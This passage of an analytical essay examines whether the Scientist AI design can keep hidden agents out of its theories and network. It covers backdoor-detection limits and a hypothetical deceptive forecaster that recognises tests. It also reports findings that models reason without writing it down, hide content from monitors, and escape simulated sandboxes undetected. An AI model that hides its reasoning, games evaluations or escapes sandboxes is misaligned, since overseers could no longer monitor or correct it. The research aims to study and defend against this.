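This is a Bayesian update in which people supply both the prior and the likelihood. In practice they would compare pairs of instructions, which is easier than naming a probability. If they find the fluffy-dog rule 1,000 times as plausible as the white-pixel rule, the fluffy-dog rule keeps that advantage however many snowy huskies the data contains. Each network handles only the kind of material it trained on, and a person generalizes from snow to grass.

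The prior determines the choice between theories B and C in the same way. If people find theory B a billion times as plausible as theory C, a query's context would have to favour C by a factor of a billion to make the two equally plausible. But human judgement is not that precise. Someone who can't tell one in a million from one in a billion leaves about ten bits undecided.

Having people make the forecasts may protect the town even more than having them set the prior. A Bayesian mixture uses the number that theory C's reasoner writes, but here a person reads the theory and works out what it implies. A text saying that a reasoner in another universe writes down river levels gives that person no number to copy. People can also reject the theory without recognising an agent in it, because an account of the river that never mentions rain is suspicious.

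### Theories too long to read

The dog instructions might fill a few pages, but an account of everything a large network has learned would be much longer. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year reads 30 million words, so a theory of a billion words would take more than 30 years. A team of readers can't just divide up the pages, because two pages that look harmless separately might together describe a planner. The team would have to check pairs of pages too, and a million pages contain about 500 billion pairs.

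Barnes hopes that AI assistants could help, for example through debate, in which AI systems argue about an answer and a person judges. But the assistant that picks out the relevant passages must be aligned and able to handle the whole text, so the guard would depend on already having a trustworthy AI.

Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. Labellers probably learn breeds more easily from examples than from descriptions, and it is much less clear how written instructions could help a person understand protein folding. Searching for a good long text is difficult too, because a text has no equivalent of the small adjustments that improve a network's parameters.

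Barnes therefore considers theories made of a neural network with notes attached, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". The search would adjust the network and the notes together. A blind person could then label photographs by checking which detectors for ears, tails and fluffy coats were active.

The notes may be false, since calling the snow detector a husky detector fits the snowy photographs perfectly. Barnes hopes people would notice this from the connections, because a husky detector that responds only to snow, and not to ears or a tail, isn't believable. But the person is now running a part of the theory that they can't read, so a hidden reasoner could again supply the answer. Barnes leaves open what notes would let people judge a large network, and calls the scheme a research proposal rather than an algorithm.

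### An agent as something that adapts

A formal test would not depend on anyone's sense of what is believable. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

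To make this precise, Kenton and colleagues pair each ordinary variable with a second one that represents how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. A change in one of these rules can then cause a change in another. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. Because the floor is icy, it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left finds it with probability 0.3. If someone changes the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left, the mouse will choose left once it has had enough trials to learn this.

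The input to the test is a set of experimental results, which show how each variable and each rule turns out when someone fixes the others. The test then has four steps:

1. For each pair of variables or rules, hold everything else fixed, change one and see whether the other changes. If it does, draw an arrow.
2. For each arrow from W's rule to V's rule, cut W off from everything it affects. If V's rule still responds to W's rule, W matters for its own sake and not only as a means to something else.
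3. Next, cut V off from everything it affects. If V's rule stops responding, V was adapting in order to influence something.
4. If an arrow passes both checks, label V a decision and W an objective. Decisions and objectives connected by such arrows belong to the same agent.

The output is a graph that marks each variable as a decision, an objective or an ordinary event, and shows which decisions belong to which agent. In the example, the mouse's choice is a decision and getting the cheese is its objective. The mouse's position is only a means to the cheese, because the mouse stops responding to changes in how slippery the ice is once its position has no effect on getting the cheese.

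### The two sluice gates

The test distinguishes the two versions of the sluice gate, which make the same choices on the ordinary river. The first is a table that opens the gate whenever it rains, and the second is a planner that compares the expected results of opening and closing it. An engineer could run the test by rebuilding the channel so that an open gate causes floods in rain and a closed gate prevents them.

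| Effect of an open gate in rain | Table's choice in rain | Planner's choice in rain |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents a flood | Open | Open |
| Causes a flood | Open | Closed |

The planner's rule changes when the river's rule changes, so the test draws an arrow from the river to the gate. If flooding no longer depends on the gate, open and closed are equally good for the planner, and it keeps the gate closed whatever the river does. The arrow therefore also passes the check in step three. The test labels the gate a decision and the flood its objective. For the table, the test finds no arrows between rules and therefore no agent.

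But the planner adapts only if it learns about the new channel. In version two as written, separate fixed tables determine the operator's beliefs. If an examiner edits only the river's rule, the operator still expects a closed gate to cause a flood, and so opens the gate. Kenton and colleagues require that the change reach the agent in a form it can respond to, as it reaches the mouse through repeated trials. A causal model in the Scientist AI has no arrows between rules, so the examiner would have to add a statement such as "an open gate prevents floods" and make the operator's beliefs depend on it.

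The result also depends on how much history the theory includes. Kenton and colleagues do not count a thermostat alone as an agent, but they count a thermostat together with its designers, who would have built it differently for a different heater. Similarly, the table becomes part of an agent if the theory includes an engineer who studied the river before writing the table.

Running every experiment takes a lot of work. Testing a single pair of variables while holding 20 other true-or-false variables fixed may require trying about a million combinations. More efficient methods exist, and experiments on a written theory are easier to run than experiments on a river.

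There may also be a warning sign that is easier to check. Researchers who study causes often assume that each rule works independently of the others. For example, the rule linking altitude to temperature is the same in every country, even though the countries' altitudes differ. Agents break this assumption. If operators open their gates when it rains, but only on rivers where this prevents floods, somebody is probably choosing the rule with the floods in mind.

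*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a score instead of a yes-or-no test. The score is how much better an observer predicts a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. When it rains, an observer who assumes that the operator wants to avoid floods can predict with certainty that the gate will be open, a gain of one bit over a coin flip. In dry weather this goal favours neither setting, so the gain is zero. If it rains on half of all days, the score is half a bit. The table gets the same score because it makes the same choices.

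### How the choice of variables changes the result

Suppose the operator minds floods only because they wet the mill's cellar. If the graph includes the cellar, the test labels the cellar the objective and the flood a means, because the operator would stop caring how the gate affects the river if the cellar were sealed. If the examiner leaves the cellar out of the graph, the test labels the flood the objective.

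The number of agents in a causal graph also depends on the graph's level of detail. In a common way of training AI systems, an "actor" chooses actions guided by a "critic", which tries to predict the reward. Kenton and colleagues' test finds two agents in the detailed graph of this system, and together they influence the world. A coarser graph of the same system has one agent, which tries to obtain reward. Kenton and colleagues show that it is a mistake to treat only the critic as an agent. The critic aims only to predict accurately, so such a graph suggests that the system isn't trying to influence the world.

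A person can also read every label in an ordinary causal graph correctly and still miss an influence. Another of their examples is a content recommender scored by a model's prediction of a user's clicks. Earlier researchers had judged this design safe because the graph contains no path from the user's changed opinions to the score. But if the designers train the click model on past users, how people's opinions respond to recommendations affects its predictions, and therefore what the system learns to recommend. The ordinary graph is the same whether or not this happens, and only the arrows between rules show the difference.

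Kenton and colleagues prove that their test gives the right graph under several assumptions, including that agents always choose the best action for their objectives. They also give cases where the test fails. It merges two agents that share an objective, such as a person and a robot assistant. It can also miss an agent that benefits only because others react to its general policy, such as a forecaster who stays accurate for years to win the town's trust.

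### Harmless agents and hidden goals

Even when the test works, it also detects harmless agents, such as the sluice operator in theory B. But in theory C, the agent's decision is the forecast itself.

An examiner can test for this difference by reversing how the town reacts, so that it evacuates when the forecast is low instead of when it is high. If theory C's reasoner wants to prevent an evacuation and knows about the reversal, it will write a high figure. Theory B's forecast stays the same, because the town's reaction doesn't affect the river.

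This experiment works if the theory describes its reasoner in statements. If the reasoner is inside a program, editing the town in the graph doesn't affect it, because it predicts the town's behaviour from its own simulated copy of the town. The forecast then stays the same, and the test doesn't detect the reasoner. The examiner would have to edit the part of the program where the reasoner gets its information about the town, which in a Game of Life universe means finding the right cells among an astronomical number. A reasoner that learned of the change might also recognise the experiment and keep its forecast the same so that people would keep using the theory.

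Finding an agent doesn't reveal its goal, either. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that choose well under a wide range of interventions. An examiner who knows such an agent's goal can work out the causal model of the world that its choices imply. The examiner does this by finding the points at which the agent switches from one option to another.

Say an operator considers a flood ten times as bad as wasting a night's water, and a storm comes with probability p. Opening the gate is worthwhile when 10 × p × q is more than 1, where q is the operator's estimate of the chance that a storm floods the river if the gate stays closed. If the operator starts opening the gate at p = 0.125, they must believe that q is 0.8. But if the examiner doesn't know how bad the operator considers a flood, the same behavior also fits an operator who thinks a flood is eight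 times as bad and q is 1, or one who thinks it is 16 times as bad and q is 0.5.

Levine notes that without further assumptions, an agent's behaviour alone cannot reveal both its goal and its model of the world. So an examiner who finds a forecaster adapting to the town may still not know whether its goal is to prevent a panic or cause a disaster. The theorem also doesn't show whether, or where, the agent stores its model.

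### Limits on any test

No test can determine, for every theory written as an unrestricted program, whether its forecasts ever depend on how people will react to them. This follows from Rice's theorem. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

For any program P, we can build a theory that runs P in the background and forecasts as theory B does, but switches to theory C's reasoner if P ever stops. This theory is malign if and only if P stops. No procedure can determine for every program whether it stops, so none can determine for every theory whether it is malign.

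The theorem still allows a test that classifies many theories correctly and returns "don't know" for the rest. A cautious designer could reject every theory in the second group, but would lose any good ones among them. The theorem also doesn't apply to a graph with a fixed number of true-or-false inputs, because an examiner could try every combination. But with 100 inputs, this would take about 40 trillion years at a billion combinations a second.

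Some kinds of finite theory are easier to check than others. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which an attacker alters a function so that it misbehaves on one randomly chosen input, the trigger, and almost no others. A defender sees the altered function and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger.

A fast defence provably exists for decision trees of moderate size, which reach each answer through a series of simple questions. A tree generally needs an unusually long branch to single out a very rare input, so the defender can flag any input that ends on one. For general circuits of moderate size, provably no fast defence works under certain cryptographic assumptions, because an attacker can scramble a circuit so that the defender cannot find the change in any reasonable time.

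In theory C, the night of the storm corresponds to the trigger. Causal graphs with small, readable tables can express any circuit, so making each table readable does not put a theory in the easy class. However, the results don't carry over exactly to theory C. Its reasoner might be easier to find because nobody has deliberately scrambled the code. But the reasoner chooses when to lie, while the guarantee for decision trees assumes a random trigger.

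### Asking the Predictor for explanations

Bengio and colleagues claim that people could detect a dominant malicious agent by asking the Predictor to explain the data. Rice's theorem doesn't refute this, because the claim covers only dominant explanations, which are easy to sample. If half the posterior weight is on theories with such an agent, and each explanation reflects one theory drawn at random from the posterior, the chance that none of ten explanations includes the agent is 1 in 1,024.

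A theory that includes an agent can have 0.1% of the weight overall but 49% in the context of one unusual query. Ten explanations of the river's ordinary record would then have only about a 1% chance of mentioning the agent, so people would need to ask for new explanations in the context of each important query.

People would also have to know which agents to worry about. An explanation of the river might mention a harmless sluice operator, and Bengio and colleagues give no rule for separating such agents from malign ones. People could try to tell them apart by asking what the Predictor would forecast if the town evacuated on low figures instead of high ones. That should expose an agent that the theory describes in statements. But if theory C dominates, its reasoner answers this question too and can give the same figure in both cases.

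Bengio and colleagues argue that if something the model has learned can be put into words, the model's sampled explanations should include one involving an agent. An explanation that merely sounded plausible would make the stated probabilities inconsistent, which training penalises. They acknowledge that the network might encode beliefs that no statement can express.

The claim is therefore much stronger for agents in a theory's statements than for agents in its code. Kenton and colleagues' test examines how a theory works instead of relying on its answers, but it needs a written theory. The designers would have to return to the 2025 plan and limit the code its causal models can contain to use this test.

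## The neural network that computes the answers

Even if the designers limited every theory to a causal graph that people can read and test, the town would still get its flood forecasts from a neural network, because nobody can work out exact answers from the theories in a reasonable time. Limiting what the theories can express would not restrict the network's computations.

### Why the answers come from a network

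An exact answer has to sum over every combination of the unobserved facts, and 60 true-or-false facts already give about 10^18 combinations for a single theory. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes training a network to estimate the total. This is a form of amortised inference, in which most of the computing happens once, during training, and each answer then takes little computing.

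Markov chain Monte Carlo is a more transparent method. It starts from one possible explanation of the data, changes it a little at a time, and counts how often each statement is true along the way. A person could follow every step, but the method is slow and can get stuck. For example, if "heavy rain and an open gate" and "light rain and a closed gate" both explain a gauge reading well, but the combinations in between explain it badly, the method may stay with one explanation and rarely visit the other. The 2025 paper therefore uses a network, even though people can't read its calculations. The paper says the machinery that computes answers "does not need to be as interpretable" as the theories.

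Networks can also miss explanations. The paper compares the search for good theories to mapping mountains blind, with only an altimeter. The mapmaker can measure height only where they stand and has to guess where the other mountains are. A network that never comes across theory B could give theory C far too much weight, even if C has very little weight under the exact posterior. The paper suggests supplying every theory that human scientists have proposed, and using wider safety margins where the network's estimates are uncertain.

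### Where an agent could be

Suppose the risk of releasing a forecast would be 0.2 under the posterior if theory C had almost no weight, but the system reports 0.001. If an agent caused the lower figure, it could be in a theory or in the network.

Theory C might have real weight in the posterior, perhaps because the query's context favours it. A network that copied the posterior perfectly would then output theory C's low figure, and further training would not help.

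Alternatively, the posterior might give theory C a weight of 0.001 while the network answers as if the weight were 0.995. In that case, the posterior is sound and the network has made an error that training should correct.

The agent may also lie outside the theories. The network's own parameters might carry out a goal-directed computation that answers ordinary queries well but gives a low figure on the night of the storm. AI safety researchers call this an inner optimiser, and nobody could find it by reading the theories.

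| Where the agent is | Effect of a stricter causal language | Effect of training closer to the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| A theory with real posterior weight | Removes it, if the language cannot express it | None |
| A theory that the network overweights | Removes the theory, though the network could still make the same errors | Corrects the weight |
| The network's parameters | None | Corrects the answers on queries that training covers |

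Training corrects errors only to the extent that they raise the training loss. If the loss is measured in bits, reporting a probability of 0.001 when the posterior gives 0.2 adds about 1.3 bits on that query. If one training query in a million is of this kind, the average loss rises by about a millionth of a bit, far less than ordinary errors elsewhere would add.

Bengio and colleagues require queries about harm to make up at least a fixed share of training. If that share were 1%, making this error on all of those queries would add about 0.013 bits to the average loss, which engineers might well notice. Making it on only one in 10,000 of them would again add about a millionth of a bit.

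### Training that ignores consequences

The 2026 paper argues that training is very unlikely to put an agent in the network's parameters, but it does not offer a way to find one there. The argument starts with a rule that the training objective, the updates to the network and the choice of which version to keep must not depend on what happens in the world when people use the answers.

Suppose two versions of the Predictor explain the river's past equally well, but one gives forecasts that lead gatekeepers to leave their gates alone, which makes the river easier to predict. If engineers released both and kept the one with the better track record, they would be selecting it for its influence on the river. Under the rule, they have to choose using records that already exist. Later training runs may include records of what happened after a release, but only as ordinary observations. The rule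 could be hard to keep in practice, since a company that drops a design because its released forecasts turned out badly has also selected on consequences.

The 2025 paper notes that an AI rewarded for long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable. The rule addresses this old worry about systems that only predict, because changing the world cannot improve a score based on a fixed set of records. But the rule doesn't settle what a network learns. A network with any goal that leads it to answer well during training gets the same score as one that answers equally well without a goal, which is why researchers worry about inner optimisers.

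Bengio and colleagues also state the rule as a symmetry. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same under every relabelling of future events that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. In one of their examples, a marker moves left or right along a number line, one step at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the probability the Predictor announces, as long as that is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in this range is therefore correct, and a Predictor could bring the marker to +5 by announcing 3/4 whenever it is below +5 and 1/4 whenever it is above.

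Left and right are interchangeable in this world, so a consequence-invariant Predictor that pushes the marker right at −3 must push it left at +3. A Predictor that steers towards +5 breaks this symmetry, because it pushes right at both places. Steering towards zero preserves the symmetry, because zero is its own mirror image.

The exact posterior provably has this symmetry. Networks in training make lopsided errors, so Bengio and colleagues require the symmetry only of the training process, which is a much weaker protection. A process meets the requirement if it is equally likely to produce a network that steers to +5 or one that steers to −5, even though both networks steer. They also say the requirement is hard to check from a system's behaviour.

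Other precautions limit what a hidden agent could do if one arose. If a question contradicts itself or the data, for example by assuming that the gate was both open and closed at midnight, its probability is undefined and training penalises no answer. A hidden agent could then answer as it liked, so the 2025 paper says questions must be consistent. Some forecasts, such as whether a bank will fail, have several correct values because people react to them. Ordinary code chooses among these values using published criteria.

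The Predictor also keeps no memory between queries. This makes a long-running scheme harder but doesn't rule one out, because the Predictor uses the same parameters for every query and can apply the same strategy each time. The question may also contain clues about the situation, and when the system estimates harm, the context can include a history of earlier queries.

Some critics doubt that limiting a system to answering questions makes it safe. If asked how to cure cancer, it might list steps that include building an AI agent to do the work. The 2025 paper accepts part of this objection, noting that if people ask for plans, picking the most probable ones could resemble maximising a reward, and dangerous subgoals could return. The 2026 design moves planning into code that people can audit and has the Predictor check each action for harm, but the paper's theorem does not cover agents built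 this way.

### The bound on dangerous Predictors

Training that favours no outcome could still produce a dangerous network by accident. Theorem 5.26 in the 2026 paper limits how often this happens.

Let H be a harm that the designers have specified, and let p be its probability under the posterior. The log-odds of H are ln(p/(1 − p)). A Predictor is dangerous if releasing its answers after the safety check would raise these log-odds by more than a limit A_safe, compared with never answering. For example, a limit of 0.69 lets the odds roughly double.

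Now sort all possible Predictors into bands by their training loss, so that those in one band are about equally far from the posterior. The theorem uses two numbers:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks have random starting parameters.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction, in any band and at any step.

The theorem states that, at every step of training, the probability of having a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell. To prove it, add up the bands:

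P(dangerous) = Σ P(dangerous | band) × P(band) ≤ Σ C_bad × R_shell × P(band) = C_bad × R_shell.

The last step holds because the probabilities of the bands sum to one. If at most one in a billion Predictors in each band is dangerous at the start, and training raises that fraction no more than a thousandfold, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

The proof is sound, but the theorem is useful only if C_bad is far smaller than 1/R_shell. Requirement 5.23 assumes only that a finite C_bad exists. With a finite number of bands, this is no real restriction, because the paper also assumes that training can't reach any set of Predictors that had zero probability at the start. For example, if one Predictor in a billion is dangerous at first and every one is dangerous by the end, C_bad is a billion and the bound is 1, which gives no protection.

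Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small because nothing steers training towards the dangerous Predictors. An accidental link could still exist, so they suggest comparing Predictors with similar losses to see whether anything training responds to, such as gradient size, predicts which ones are dangerous. They also suggest searching narrow bands for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it.

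R_shell is especially hard to measure in the low-loss bands, which matter most. A network with random parameters makes nearly random predictions, so random sampling would almost never find one with a loss as low as a finished Predictor's. It is also unclear whether the rare networks that reach such a loss are mostly honest. Much the same question arose for short programs, because a deceiver with a simple goal can be shorter than an honest program.

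A further assumption, guardrail adequacy, is that if the system gave the exact posterior's answers and applied its safety check to each one, the total added risk over the whole deployment would stay below A_safe. Checking each answer does not guarantee this. For example, if each released answer adds 0.01 to the log-odds of a disaster and the effects add up, 1,000 answers raise the log-odds by 10. This multiplies the odds by about 22,000, so a risk of one in a million becomes about 2%. If the posterior fails this condition, networks very close to it will probably fail too, and R_shell could be close to one.

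LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and not as an absolute guarantee.

### Ten thousand errors

To show why R_shell might be tiny, Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's messages. The harm is severe damage to the mental health of 100 users who were well at the start. It requires gradual influence over a long period, so the Predictor has to let through 100 harmful messages to each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of the Predictors in a band would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that would make all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^(−20,000).

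Even if not all of the errors were needed and any 5,000 were enough, the fraction would still be below 10^(−6,900).

The errors may not be independent, because a network uses the same parameters to judge all 10,000 messages, so one flaw can produce all the errors. Suppose one Predictor in a million rates a message as safe whenever it sounds kind. If the chatbot's manipulation always sounds kind, the fraction of dangerous Predictors is at least one in a million, however the others rate the messages. Such a flaw doesn't require an agent. An inner optimiser would also link the errors, because they would all serve a single goal. Bengio and colleagues call the 1% illustrative and point out that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but they have not shown that R_shell is small for any specific harm.

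An appendix to the paper replaces the independence assumption with a geometric argument. It treats a Predictor's errors as a vector with one dimension per query. With a billion queries, of which 10,000 matter for the harm, a vector in a random direction has on average 0.001% of its squared length in the dimensions that matter. If a dangerous Predictor needs at least 1% there, the appendix's formula puts the fraction of directions that meet this threshold below 10^(−12,000,000).

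Real networks don't make errors in random directions, because changing one parameter alters many answers at once. The appendix allows for this and warns that the estimate can break down if the harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the training loss. Errors on queries that training seldom covers would be an example.

The argument is also limited to harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. The flood might require only two errors, a low forecast of the river and a low estimate of the harm from releasing that forecast. Even if these errors were independent and each had a 1% chance, both would occur in one Predictor in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues exclude harms from uncoordinated mistakes from the theorem, so the town would need some other protection against them.

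### Beliefs that no statement expresses

The Explainer might expose an inner optimiser if the optimiser's reasoning had to pass through the statements people read. Bengio and colleagues expect that penalising false or inconsistent probabilities during training will force much of that reasoning through those statements.

Suppose a flood requires ten things to happen in turn, each with probability 0.9 given the ones before. The probability of a flood is then 0.9^10, or about 0.35. To report 0.05 instead, a network could lower each figure to 0.74. Few readers would object to any one of these figures, but each would incur a penalty of about a tenth of a bit if training tested it. In this example, the training penalty provides more protection than the reader does.

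That penalty applies only to what the network puts into statements, so it misses any beliefs that no statement can express. Bengio and colleagues concede that this leaves the latent-knowledge problem only partly solved. The network might also compute a conclusion in its hidden layers that never appears in an answer. Bengio and colleagues' definition of a cautious Predictor allows this because it tests only for misplaced confidence in the answers.

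They reply that a dangerous inner optimiser would have to either appear in the explanations or keep giving wrong answers about harm, and that the theorem shows the latter is improbable. If an agent stays out of the explanations, safety therefore depends on C_bad and R_shell, not on anything a person can read.

### Whether written reasoning shows the computation

Researchers cannot yet test this on a Scientist AI, but they have studied a similar question in language models, which often write out a "chain of thought" before answering. A monitor that reads this text can catch a model planning something harmful, provided the text reflects the computation. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that read the chain of thought did better than those that saw only a model's actions. Leading models were generally but not perfectly open to this kind of monitoring, and longer chains of thought were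 usually easier to monitor.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models were poor at controlling the content of their chains of thought, which suggested they might also be poor at disguising their reasoning. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell quickly with more training after the initial text-prediction stage.

Results from later in the year are less reassuring. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models that predict text better can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but based on both, the team expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through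 their chain of thought.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, found the same trend. Its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening faster than AISI anticipated.

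The Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives some of AISI's figures. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only by telling the models to do it, so the result doesn't show how often they would do it unprompted.

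Watching only what a model does is not a reliable substitute. AISI tested whether models could escape from simulated sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of escape attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try.

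All of these models learned by imitating text, and most were then trained with reinforcement learning. The Scientist AI's designers reject both methods, so the findings on control over written reasoning may not carry over. The finding on unwritten reasoning is more relevant because that ability goes with better prediction, which the Scientist AI's training also aims for. A Predictor that could do 40 minutes of mathematics without writing anything down would depend less on the Explainer's statements, and a reader would learn less from them about how it reached its answers.

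Training can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's output. It made monitoring easier in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. In models they hadn't altered in this way, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses. But a private code would also carry information about the output, so the reward doesn't by itself ensure that the words mean what a reader takes them to mean.

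## What predictive power is lost by requiring readable theories

Better training can only bring the network's forecasts closer to what the theories imply. If no theory in the language describes the river well, a network that matches the posterior perfectly will still forecast badly. The predictive power lost by requiring readable theories therefore depends on how much of the world the language can describe, and on whether a computer can find the right description.

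### The argument that little is lost

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* bases its case on science. Scientists write theories in words and equations that people can read, and these theories explain a great deal of data. They mostly do so with help from tools such as simulators, which work out what the equations imply. In the Scientist AI, a neural network would work out these implications.

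The paper also claims that this arrangement can predict at least as well as a single large network trained directly on the data. A graph of small mechanisms keeps separate influences apart, so it should predict better in new situations. If the town fits a wider sluice gate, for example, a theory with a separate rule for the gate needs only that rule replaced, whereas a network that has mixed the gate's effect with the rain's may have to relearn how the whole river behaves. Readable theories may also need less data. The laws of physics take few bits to state, so a few well-chosen experiments could in principle identify them, and the theory can then generate as much training data as the network needs. The paper argues for these advantages but does not test them experimentally.

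Bengio and colleagues (2026) address the narrower worry that a system trained on attributed statements might lose a language model's ability to predict the next word of almost any text. They claim (Claim 4.9) that a Predictor that approximates its target well can still, in principle, recover these predictions.

The argument is that contextualization adds information about who said what and removes nothing, and that a question about the next word can be expressed as true-or-false statements. Suppose a letter to the newspaper begins "The gate stayed". One statement is true if the next word is "shut", another if it is "open", and so on through the vocabulary. The Predictor's probabilities for these statements give the next-word distribution. A vocabulary of 100,000 words needs 100,000 statements, but drawing one word from that distribution takes only about 17 questions, because each question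 can halve the list of remaining words.

Bengio and colleagues call the claim an engineering requirement and have not checked whether current training methods meet it. The requirement also applies to the Predictor, so it doesn't imply that anyone could read how the Predictor reached a prediction.

Claim 4.9 depends on the target being good. To predict the letter well, the posterior must include theories of the people who write letters, including what they know and want. The designers' language can express such theories because it allows code of any length, which is also why it can express theory C. A language strict enough to exclude planners would have worse theories of letter writers, and a Predictor trained on them would approximate a worse target. The claim is therefore no reassurance for anyone who plans to keep agents out by restricting the language.

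### Readable laws from few experiments

A readable theory is useful only if something can find it. Five variables can form 29,281 different causal graphs without loops, and 20 variables can form more than 10^72. Bengio and colleagues cite 2022 work by Tristan Deleu and colleagues, which used generative flow networks, as an early implementation of their approach. Its graphs, however, were tiny compared with a theory of the world.

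More recent systems have a language model write candidate theories as formulas or code, then use ordinary statistics to test them. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that keeps a pool of candidate laws, fits the numbers in each, and weights the laws by an approximation to Bayes' rule. It chooses the next experiment by finding conditions where the leading laws predict different results. If the best law fits badly, the language model proposes more. The language model only proposes laws, so every prediction comes from a law that a person can read.

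One test used 57 simulated chemical reactions. The system had to find a formula that predicts a reaction's speed from seven inputs, such as temperature, acidity and chemical concentrations. It passed if its error on new conditions was below 0.05 on a logarithmic scale. After 25 measurements, the system passed in 78.4% of runs, compared with 15.8% for an earlier system that also wrote formulas.

Murphy also gave the measurements directly to a language model and asked it to predict new results without writing a law. The readable laws predicted better from the same number of experiments. The same was true for blood glucose in 30 simulated diabetes patients and for the electrical activity of simulated neurons.

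These results support the claim that readable theories can predict well, but the test conditions favoured them. Data were scarce, and Murphy did not give the two methods equal computing power. In the glucose test, the system started with four hand-written models of the body, which the language model did not receive as working code. For insulin levels, the readable theories only matched simple statistical baselines, including a linear formula based on recent readings and doses. None of these tests used a large network trained on a lot of data, the conditions in which neural networks do best.

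A readable theory can also predict well without being true. For example, the glucose simulator tracks 13 hidden quantities per patient, but the system's theories could have at most six. A false theory can be hard to spot even when it is readable. In one reaction, the true speed kept rising as a substance became more concentrated. After 15 measurements, the system favoured a plausible-looking law under which the speed levels off, and it failed the test. The earlier system passed with a messier formula, which gave tiny exponents to four inputs that had no effect.

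*Schema* (2026) extends the approach to unfamiliar environments that an AI agent has to explore. The agent writes programs describing how the environment works, checks them against what has happened so far, and uses them to plan. *Schema* reports that the agent discovers the environments' mechanisms as well as people do.

Murphy's main tests involve enzymes and neurons, which don't plan, so these tests provide little evidence about how much predictive power is lost by excluding agents. Murphy also states that it does not try to learn another agent's policy by watching that agent.

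### Programs that predict people

People do plan, so predicting their behaviour is a harder test. Psychologists traditionally describe choices with short equations built on a few ideas, such as repeating whatever has paid off. Li, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, note that such simple frameworks often fail to capture real behaviour. They trained neural networks with only one to four units on the choices of individual people and animals in six reward-learning tasks. These networks often predicted choices better than the classical equations, and about as well as larger networks. The equations therefore missed something that a predictor tracking only a handful of numbers could capture.

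Readable programs can recover some of the lost predictive power. Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, had a language model write programs that predict choices, then repeatedly revise the best ones. For each of three species doing a reward-learning task, the resulting programs predicted choices better than the best existing cognitive models. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* describes a similar method that rewards programs for being short as well as accurate. Some of the programs made new predictions that the researchers confirmed by reanalysing existing data.

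Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, tested DisCo, which also uses a language model to evolve programs. They fitted each model's parameters to the first half of a person's trials and scored its predictions on the second half, using people whose data was not used in the search. The score, BIC, measures how badly a model predicts and adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter, so lower is better. Dividing a difference in BIC by 1.39 converts it to bits. The table compares the best hand-written model for each task with DisCo's best average result.

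| Task | Hand-written model (BIC) | DisCo (BIC) | DisCo's advantage per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning two steps ahead | 255.2 | 221.2 | 0.25 bits |
| Learning which option pays | 76.1 | 70.6 | 0.09 bits |
| Recognising words seen before | 61.8 | 52.0 | 0.14 bits |

All these models are readable, so the gaps show how much the experts' own theories had missed. They don't show what readability costs.

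The planning task also gives a rough estimate of how much predictive power is lost by excluding planners. Each person makes a first choice that leads, with some randomness, to one of two second choices, which may pay money. One of the hand-written models learns only from past rewards. The other also works out where each first choice is likely to lead, so it contains a planner. The model without a planner scores 257.9 and the one with a planner scores 255.2, where lower is better. This is an advantage of about 0.02 bits per trial after the parameter penalty, or about 210 bits in total over the test group of about 110 people with 100 scored trials each.

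This loss comes from leaving out planning rather than from requiring readability, since psychologists can read both models. It may also be avoidable, because DisCo's searches from these two models ended with nearly identical scores, 221.2 and 221.3. But the search could add planning to either model or remove it, so the result doesn't show that a good theory of these people can do without a planner.

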